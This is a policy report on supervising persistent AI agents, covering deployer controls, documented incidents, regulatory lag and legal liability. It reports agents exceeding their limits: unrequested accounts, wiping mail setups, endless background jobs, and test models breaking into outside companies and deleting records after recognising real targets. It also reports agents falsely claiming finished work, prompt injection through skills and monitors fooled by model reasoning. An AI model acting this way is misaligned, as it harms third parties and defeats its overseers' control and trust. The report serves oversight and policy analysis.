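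Third parties who write skills for agents can also loosen supervision. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) analysed 1.53 million skills from GitHub and estimated that about one in 17 contains a line that reduces human control, such as an instruction to proceed without asking. About 70% of these lines applied in all circumstances. Most were meant to keep a job from stalling, but a deployer who installs such a skill may lose a checkpoint without knowing it. The skill can override a checkpoint that exists only as an instruction. It can sometimes also bypass a checkpoint built into code, by telling the agent to add an option that suppresses the request for approval.

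### Rare errors and many wakes

Supervision that seems adequate for one agent may not be adequate for a million. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat wakes 17,520 times a year. If one wake in 100,000 does serious harm (a rate invented for illustration) and the wakes are independent, the agent has about a 16% chance of doing serious harm within a year (1 − 0.99999^17,520). Each day, a million such agents would wake 48 million times and do serious harm about 480 times.

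An owner who watched every wake would wait an average of 5.7 years to see a harmful one, and few people would still be paying attention by then. If every harmful action needed the owner's approval, and owners caught as small a share as Anthropic's testers did, about 415 a day would still get through. At auto mode's success rate in the same trial, about 53 a day would get through, and one agent's yearly risk would fall to about 2%.

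Real agents would not fit these assumptions exactly. OpenClaw skips a wake when nothing is due, which lowers the total. The assumption of independence is more misleading, because many agents share the same model, harness and skills. A faulty update could therefore cause a year's worth of errors in one afternoon, and a daily average would not show this risk.

### The deployer's controls

The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* recommends treating an agent's autonomy and authority as adjustable settings. In practice, a deployer has seven main ways to adjust them.

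| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Use of tools and accounts outside the agent's job | Misuse of the tools and accounts the job requires |
| Isolation | Damage to the rest of the machine or network | Harm done through any account the agent can still reach |
| Spending caps | Runaway bills and large purchases | Harm that costs almost nothing, such as a leaked file |
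| Logs | Repeated or hidden errors, if someone reads the logs | The first error |
| Expiry dates | Agents that outlive their purpose | Anything that happens before the date |
| Revoked credentials | Further use of an account, by any copy of the agent | Data the agent has already taken, and other credentials |
| Shutdown | Further work by that program | Other programs, copies and people already acting on its requests |

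Narrow permissions are the most basic of these, yet only 53% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey restricted what their agents could access. Anthropic's own apps let users choose, for each action, whether to always allow it, require approval or block it. A block in Claude Code applies even in the mode that bypasses the other checks. But permissions can't capture everything an owner intends, and *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode stopped it.

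Isolation can reduce approval fatigue because fewer actions need a person's approval. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only within its workspace and blocks network access by default. InfoQ (2026) reported that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. However, an agent that handles email or shopping needs network access, and each connection it is allowed restores some of the risk. Isolation also often prevents companies' security software from monitoring what an agent does inside its sandbox, according to Forkast.

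Spending caps are better at catching waste than harm. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. One of them told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and the conversation went on for at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, which is less than OpenClaw's own estimate for a single wake with full conversation history and too little to trigger any sensible spending cap.

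Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions. A deployer can't rely on an agent's own account instead, because some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested reported finishing jobs they had not finished. A useful log is one that the harness writes and the agent cannot edit. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies to keep a durable record of what each agent did and under whose authority. The agencies also recommend checking permission at each action, since a check made only at startup may be out of date by the time a persistent agent acts.

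Expiry dates on permissions help prevent an agent's authority from gradually expanding. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduced agents as cautious pilots and then relaxed the confirmation rules little by little, until the agents had far more authority than anyone had decided to give them. If permissions lapse every month, somebody has to decide whether to renew them, though that person may renew out of habit, a form of approval fatigue. Deployers currently choose the expiry date, although some proposals would make time limits compulsory.

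### Stopping a persistent agent

A chatbot does nothing between messages, so closing it ends its work. A persistent agent may have started other programs that can keep running after it stops. When a researcher asked Ash, one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, to keep a file up to date and monitor it, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed the dangers, including that the scripts would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Another agent, Flux, created a scheduled job to check for messages indefinitely.

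Telling an agent to stop may not work either. After an argument with a researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no tool for ignoring messages or halting itself.

A deployer who wants to be sure that an agent has stopped therefore has several things to do:

1. Revoke its credentials at each service. This cuts off every copy of the agent at once, wherever it runs. Changing a password may not be enough, because access keys and open logins can remain valid.
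2. Stop the harness and make sure that the machine won't restart it automatically. An agent with a model on the same machine can go on working with local files after it loses its accounts.
3. Find and end the background programs and scheduled jobs that it created, including any on other machines.
4. Cancel the work it has passed on. Another agent may be halfway through a delegated task, and a supplier may be preparing an order.
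5. Look for copies and backups. A restored backup can bring back the agent's notes, schedule and goals, and any credentials that are still valid.

The deployer should save the logs before wiping the machine, since they may be the only evidence of what the agent did and what it left behind. Even a thorough shutdown can't recall a sent email or a published file.

People can supervise or stop an agent only if they remember it exists. Moltbook's exposed database listed about 88 agents for each owner, and an owner with that many could lose track of a few. In a company, the person who set up an agent may change jobs. If the agent uses that person's account, it will probably fail when the company closes the account, but if it has its own account, it may keep running with nobody reading its alerts. Colleagues may be afraid to turn it off because they don't know what depends on it.

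For now, the bill may be the most dependable reminder that an agent is still running. One OpenClaw user in Ma and colleagues' collection found they had been paying a premium model's rates for 48 heartbeats a day, just to check whether anything was scheduled. As models get cheaper, a forgotten agent becomes easier to overlook, and one that runs a free model on a home computer generates no bill. Its owner might notice it only when a stranger complains, and the stranger may have no way to find out who is responsible for it.

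## What has gone wrong so far?

The known failures of persistent agents have three main causes. Some agents did more than their owners meant them to, some made poor decisions during long runs, and some relied on insecure websites or add-ons. The most serious incidents of 2026, however, happened during security tests, when AI models broke into the systems of outside organisations.

### A dating profile its owner never asked for

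In early 2026 Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do. He told it to join Moltbook and other platforms, according to an AFP report in Taipei Times (2026). The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo said he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am", as quoted in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

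The agent did not break any technical limit. Luo's instruction could be read as covering a dating site, and he had given the agent the access it needed to open an account. But he meant something narrower, and a human assistant would probably have checked before signing an employer up for one. Requiring his approval for every new account would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have interrupted the work he wanted done.

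AFP also found that one of MoltMatch's most popular profiles used a model's photos without her consent, though a person could have set up that profile as easily as an agent. Despite the news coverage, the site was tiny, with nine matches for its third-ranked "most wanted" profile.

### Project Vend

Project Vend is the best-known test of an agent's judgement over a long period. In March and April 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in a chat channel, while people did the physical work. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

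Claudius lost the most money by buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. None of these mistakes was serious alone, but the shop lost money because Claudius kept making them and did not reliably learn from them.

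Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now had newer models, better records of stock and costs, and a second agent acting as its chief executive. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic credited this more to the required checks than to the chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervising agent built on a similar model can have the same weakness as the agent it supervises.

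The *Wall Street Journal* tested a version of the shop in its newsroom late that year. Journalists talked Claudius into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost hundreds of dollars. After Anthropic added the chief executive, a reporter used forged board documents to make everything free again. Newer models may well price goods better, but the trial mainly tested whether an agent can withstand people who want something from it, and an agent that negotiates with strangers for months will meet many of them.

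### Insecure websites and skills

Even an agent that follows its instructions perfectly can be at risk from a website it uses. On 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook opened, the news site 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent there. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents and login tokens for the site's 1.5 million agents. Moltbook fixed the fault within hours of Wiz's warning. Schlicht had said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site because he had an AI assistant build it.

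Outsiders could change the data as well as read it. This is worse on a forum for agents than on one for people, because the agents kept returning and took in whatever they found. Without touching an owner's computer, an attacker could plant a post that reached an agent with access to the owner's email and files, so even owners who had secured their machines well could be exposed.

Skills create the same problem inside the agent. Cisco's security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent data to an outsider and used prompt injection, all without the user's knowledge. They also found that the skill registry did too little to keep out malicious submissions. A malicious skill needs very little code because it can instruct the agent to act with permissions the owner has already granted.

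### Agents of Chaos

In the February 2026 study *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, used email and shared chat servers, and could run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Researchers, including both the agents' owners and strangers, tried to break the agents and found at least ten significant security breaches. The study also recorded agents starting endless background jobs.

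Many of the failures involved authority. The agents did most of what strangers asked if the request did not look harmful, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. They also judged requests by their wording. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it disclosed the number and bank details.

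In another failure, an agent's action was out of proportion to the request. A researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so, with the researcher's encouragement, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website. In other cases, agents accepted impostors as their owners and passed unsafe practices on to one another. Agents also resisted some attacks. For example, they refused to help forge an email's sender.

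Shapira and colleagues looked for ways agents could fail, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. They did not try to estimate how often failures happen. The study also provides less evidence about unattended work than its setting suggests, because people prompted most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely planned work for themselves even when told to act autonomously. Its best evidence is about what happens when an agent with memory and accounts interacts with people other than its owner.

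### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face intrusion

During an OpenAI test in July 2026, AI models reached the internet without permission and broke into internal systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its products. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test.

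Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with safeguards on, also took part. In a later technical report, OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their assignment. All three can occur when persistent agents do ordinary work.

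| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to a test and let the test continue |
| 8 July | Agents under test reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into part of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts an investigation |
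| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its own tests and finds three incidents |
| 28 July | The UK's AI Security Institute detects an incident in one of its tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| 4 August | The UK institute discloses its incident |
| 5 August | Meta discloses an incident |

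Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. Its investigators used their own AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

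OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have. The company took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July, but it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet on 8 July. The alert on 19 July was about agents' activity inside OpenAI, and staff found the connection to Hugging Face only when they followed it up. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

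OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had happened. Three researchers spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Disclosures by Anthropic, the UK government and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during these runs. The incidents also happened in tests without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

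The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it continued in most of Anthropic's later reruns. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, arguing that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

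In September, Anthropic changed its view after a fuller assessment, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuit of their task. The company regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its target's records, which the July account had not mentioned. It disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed and that went undetected for about seven months. The Office of Representative Casar had already complained to the company that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for roughly three months.

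The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. The institute found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it.

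Meta published the least. It said one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service after a testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). According to a letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), one of several inquiries that followed, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and the partner was again Irregular. Nine days after Meta launched its consumer agent Muse, the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* said the company was still investigating the incident.

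### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Its plan for preventing a repeat includes stronger isolation for tests, automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a central team for handling incidents. OpenAI also built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's harness with ChatGPT's system prompt. If that result holds up, the July incident is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's products would do the same thing, and a developer who puts the same model in a carelessly built harness could lose much of the protection.

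Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training. It then built a classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to verify this before every test. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, as it did in these cases, the model has to guess what the tester would want.

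These changes reduce the danger but do not remove it. In a simulation based on the worst incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. But new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

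### Limits of the incident data

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for persistent agents from these cases, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many actions they take. Fifty harmful incidents a year would be far more worrying among 10,000 agents than among 10 million.

Even where the number of runs is known, the rates are hard to apply. The UK institute recorded unauthorised actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's July review found them in six of 141,006, or about 0.004%. The rates differ mainly because the institute counted runs of particular hacking challenges with internet access, while Anthropic searched a large and varied set of tests. Neither rate applies to agents doing everyday tasks such as booking restaurants.

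Much of the reporting is also voluntary. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI had published its own, and a company that never searches its records has none to disclose. A rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are causing more harm or that companies are disclosing more of it. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would penalise those that searched most thoroughly.

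Many harms probably go unnoticed. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and the company had to use Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The owner of an OpenClaw agent may never read its log. Someone who receives a wrong invoice or loses a booking may not know that an agent was involved, and will probably blame human error.

Public databases of AI incidents can't fill these gaps because they rely heavily on news reports, which favour strange incidents over routine ones. Reporters covered a surprise dating profile and an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer, but they would not cover a hundred duplicate orders. The databases can also introduce errors. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes the profile with the model's stolen photos to OpenClaw, in a summary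 labelled as AI-generated, although AFP found only that the profile existed. The entry on Meta's test in the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* is more careful and describes what the AI model "reportedly" did.

Meta and Google could publish better figures on the agents they host. They know how many of their customers' agents are running and could report the number of complaints, reversed payments and blocked actions per million tasks.

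## Why do rules lag behind technology, and how long did it take before?

Lawmakers seldom know what a new technology will do until many people use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

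A technology becomes harder to control as people build their lives and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct change. For example, a firm that has let an agent answer its suppliers for a year, and has moved the staff who did that work, will resist a rule that makes it move them back.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He preferred technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply, and he distrusted large, capital-intensive projects with long lead times, such as nuclear power stations. An OpenClaw agent does well by that test, since its deployer can correct it by editing a text file. But Collingridge also asked how quickly and cheaply society can steer a technology, and self-hosted agents do badly on that measure because no one can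 change all of them.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes a "pacing problem" in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he attributed this to gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulatory procedures and slow courts, which leave some problems under outdated rules and others without any meaningful rules.

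Faster lawmaking would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators still wouldn't know what to put in a law. The pacing problem is that laws take too long to pass even when legislators know what to write. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* defends soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and other expectations that governments do not directly enforce, but only as the least bad option.

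In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that periodic compliance checks cannot keep up with AI systems that keep changing after release, and they recommend continuous monitoring. Banifatemi is an executive at Cognizant, which sells a monitoring product that the article praises. Still, the argument fits persistent agents, whose memory and skills can change between inspections.

### Five delays

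Norm lag is the total time people take to notice a problem, decide to act, draft a rule, bring it into effect and enforce it. These delays have different causes.

People take longest to notice harm when it is scattered or when nobody connects it with its cause. Anthropic had complete records of its own tests but still took about seven months to find one of its incidents.

Before people act, they have to agree that existing rules fall short and that fixing them is their job. Companies with a lot to lose organise more easily than members of the public who each lose a little. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that this advantage lets the largest technology companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

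Drafting is hard because the wording has to suit products that do not exist yet. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, illustrates this with car brakes. A law requiring anti-lock brakes would rule out any other brake that works as well. A law setting a maximum stopping distance would allow those brakes but still rule out a car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A law telling manufacturers to preserve human life would cover every invention but give them no guidance. Drafters face the same choice with agents. They could require a permission request before each purchase, which would entrench a safeguard that people tend to click through, or they could require "effective oversight", which would leave developers unsure how to comply.

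Bennett Moses proposed that legislatures set broad goals and let expert agencies update the details. This has become harder in the United States. Dickinson describes how agencies must analyse the costs of a rule, invite comments and prepare for lawsuits, so even routine rules take a long time. The proposal also relied on a doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024.

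Once adopted, a rule often takes effect slowly because companies need time to comply, which is why the EU AI Act phases in its duties over several years. Enforcing a rule then requires identifying who broke it, gathering evidence and usually going to court, and the first cases may depend on how the rule is interpreted.

### Is "law lags" the right diagnosis?

Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks people complain too readily about law falling behind. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that all conduct is already subject to law, whatever tools people use. Killing someone with a newly invented device is still murder. Judges cannot refuse a case because its facts are new, so they extend old rules by analogy. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, gives the example of a Massachusetts court that readily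 accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, since earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams.

In her account, new technology creates a need for legal change in four situations:

- A new activity needs rules of its own.
- Nobody is sure how the old rules apply.
- The old rules cover too much or too little.
- The reason for an old rule has disappeared.

People say the law lags when a rule is unclear and when it is obsolete, but these problems call for different remedies. An unclear rule may need only a court decision or a line of official guidance, while an obsolete one may need repeal.

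A rule can also target the wrong thing. Some American states wanted to keep land open for grazing, so they let farmers claim compensation for cattle damage only if they had put up a proper fence. Then barbed wire made fencing cheap, and the laws stopped protecting the open range.

Dickinson goes further and argues that general law, such as fraud and negligence law, rarely needs special statutes to supplement it. His main cautionary example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to target hackers. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. The act also punished people who "exceed authorized access", so an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy was arguably committing a crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by six votes to three, after lower courts had disagreed about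 it for years.

The example also counts against Dickinson's proposal that judges adapt the law case by case, since they needed 25 years after the 1996 amendment to settle the meaning of one phrase. General law does apply from the first day, but courts depend on somebody bringing a case. If an agent sends wrong invoices to a hundred people, each may have a good legal claim, but few will pay a lawyer to pursue it, and some will never learn who ran the agent.

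Bennett Moses calls the common law slow and piecemeal, and she accepts that the image of law struggling to catch up contains "an important insight". But she objects to treating every new technology as a legal emergency. How much general law can do depends on the case, and there have already been several cases involving software that acts unattended.

### The Morris worm, 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. He wanted to expose weak security without disrupting anyone's work, according to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). The program checked whether each machine already had a copy. Morris feared that programmers would block it by making their machines falsely report one, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported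 a copy. He badly underestimated how often these checks would happen, and machines filled up with copies and crashed. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the program, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

The worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office. University experts did most of the work to remove it, and most sites were clear within two days. DARPA, the defence research agency that had created the internet's forerunner, then acted unusually fast. Two of its scientists proposed a permanent response team six days later, and DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on 14 November, 12 days after Morris released the worm, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*.

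CERT could give advice but could not make anyone follow it, so installing repairs was the slow part. Programmers at Berkeley published a fix within two days, but GAO found that several software companies had supplied none after more than a month. Some sites had a fix for a different flaw but failed to install it on every machine, and intruders got in through the machines they had missed. The OpenClaw Foundation has the same difficulty getting its updates installed today.

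No federal law dealt specifically with viruses or worms, and in June 1989 GAO warned that the 1986 computer crime act was untried in such cases and left important terms undefined. The act still proved sufficient to convict Morris in January 1990. The Associated Press (1990) reported that the jury's verdict was the first conviction under the act for breaking into a federal computer network. In May, 18 months after the worm, the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. In 1994, Congress amended the act to explicitly cover sending harmful code.

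Bennett Moses is partly right about this case, because prosecutors did not have to wait for a new law. But they relied on a special computer statute, the same one Dickinson uses to show the danger of special statutes. No law would have helped in the first two days, when the damage was happening.

### Automated trading, 2010–2018

By 2010, trading programs that bought and sold within fractions of a second accounted for around half of US share trading. On the afternoon of 6 May, an investment company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts that follow the share market. The program adjusted its speed to the volume of trading and ignored the price. Other firms' programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In what became known as the flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points below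 the previous day's close before recovering much of the loss within half an hour.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No official could have made that decision in time. The exchange could act that quickly because the rule was already in code that every order had to pass through.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, approved circuit breakers for individual shares on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. They paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In November the SEC also required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before sending them to an exchange. It could move quickly because it had proposed that rule in January, before the crash, and had already done much of the drafting.

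The rule on brokers had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms, broke it. On 1 August 2012, Knight was using new software on seven of its eight servers, but the eighth still had old code, which kept sending orders without recognising that they had already been filled. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made them run the old code too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

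Knight had no quick way to shut off its system. The SEC fined it $12 million in October 2013, in the first case under the 2010 rule. US exchanges began offering kill switches, which cancel a firm's orders and block new ones, and the European Union required algorithmic trading firms to have one. The EU passed that law in 2014 but postponed its start by a year, to January 2018, because regulators and firms needed more time to build their systems.

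Even a regulator with wide powers can be slow to work out what happened. The SEC and the US futures regulator took almost five months to publish their full account of the flash crash. Prosecutors did not announce charges against Navinder Sarao, a London trader accused of contributing to it, until April 2015. The SEC ordered a single database of all US share orders in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

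### robots.txt, 1994–2022

The first web crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically and follow their links, appeared in 1993. Some overwhelmed small websites with requests. Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran an early website, proposed a remedy in February 1994, and by the end of June the people who wrote crawlers had agreed to it on a mailing list. A website's owner puts a text file called robots.txt at a standard address to list the parts of the site that crawlers should avoid, and crawlers are supposed to read the file first and obey it.

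Nothing forced crawlers to comply, as the founding document acknowledged, but the major search engines followed the convention anyway. In 1996, Koster submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, but the draft lapsed. Google revived the effort in 2019, and the task force published a formal standard in September 2022.

The 28 years usually given for the robots.txt standard exaggerate how far the norm lagged behind the technology, because most of the benefit came in the first few months. Formal standardization mainly settled details that crawlers handled differently, such as what to do when the file is unavailable. The standard includes a warning that robots.txt does not control access, so websites that need to keep a crawler out still have to block it.

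### What made the difference

| Starting point | Early response | Later formal rule | First charge or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | CERT, after 12 days | Law on sending harmful code, after almost 6 years | Sentence, after 18 months |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Circuit breakers for single shares, after 35 days | Price limits for single shares, at first as a pilot, after 35 months | Charges against Sarao, after almost 5 years |
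| Knight Capital, August 2012 | SEC meeting on trading technology, after 2 months | Compulsory EU kill switch, after 5 years and 5 months | SEC fine, after 14 months |
| First web crawlers, 1993 | robots.txt, after about a year | Internet standard, after 29 years | None, as compliance is voluntary |

In three of these cases the delay is measured from a shock, which makes the rule-makers look faster than they were. Automated trading, for example, had been growing for years before 2010. Four cases are also too few to prove a pattern, and they are well known partly because somebody responded. Still, the quick responses had some features in common, and only some of those apply to persistent agents.

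The worm and the flash crash were impossible to miss, because computers stopped working in one and share prices collapsed on live television in the other. The July 2026 intrusions were a similar shock for AI companies, which changed their testing within weeks. But the intrusions happened in security tests, and ordinary persistent agents have had no comparable disaster. Their known failures are mostly small and scattered, such as an unwanted dating profile or a leaked email, and a wrong booking doesn't stop anything else from working.

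Trading rules also worked quickly because orders pass through a limited number of brokers and exchanges, all of which the SEC can regulate. Hosted agents have similar chokepoints. Meta can change every copy of Muse, and a payment company can refuse an agent's purchases. Self-hosted agents have weaker chokepoints, sometimes only the services they use. Their situation is closer to that of the internet in 1988, when each site looked after its own machines.

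After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC could demand records from every broker involved, and regulators still needed almost five months to explain it. Regulators have much less information about agents. No public body knows how many persistent agents are running, and the best records are privately held. A serious incident involving agents could therefore take much longer to reconstruct.

Shared interests helped most when nobody had the power to compel. The universities that CERT advised were losing their own computers, and search engines needed websites to stay open to them. Knight also lost its own money. People who deploy agents share some interests with everyone else, since they want to avoid runaway bills and stolen passwords. But a deployer who turns on auto-approve saves time, while a stranger may receive the wrong invoice or have their private details leaked. Goodwill is a poor substitute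 for liability in such cases, because the deployer benefits and someone else is harmed.

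## Who answers in law for what an agent does?

The deployer usually answers for what an agent does. The agent cannot, because the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can own money, make promises or defend a lawsuit. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as the premise of an opinion by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert group that advises on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce published the opinion's final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

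The taskforce concluded that existing law can resolve most disputes about harm that AI systems cause by accident. Its opinion does not bind courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. A victim will therefore usually have some kind of claim, but whether it succeeds depends on whom they sue and what they have to prove.

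### Is an agent like an employee?

The law of agency covers people who act for others. A shop manager who orders stock binds the owner (the principal) to pay for it. The owner can be bound even if the manager exceeded a private spending limit, as long as the owner led the supplier to believe the manager had authority. The manager owes the owner loyalty. Under a related rule, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

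Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies these ideas to AI in *Governing AI Agents*. Kolt finds that comparing AI agents with human agents is a good way to identify the problems. A principal knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, has to leave it some discretion and can't be sure it is loyal. For example, a shopping agent might favour sellers that pay its developer.

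The comparison with human agents works less well for the remedies. Principals usually control human agents by rewarding good work, monitoring them and penalising disloyalty. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's shop, sold metal cubes below cost, and it had no salary that could be cut as a penalty.

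The difference also affects what victims have to prove. An employer is automatically liable only if an employee has committed a wrong, and software can't commit one in law. Someone who sues over an agent's mistake will therefore generally have to show that the deployer or another person was careless. If a human assistant had made the same mistake, the victim could have sued the employer based on the assistant's carelessness alone.

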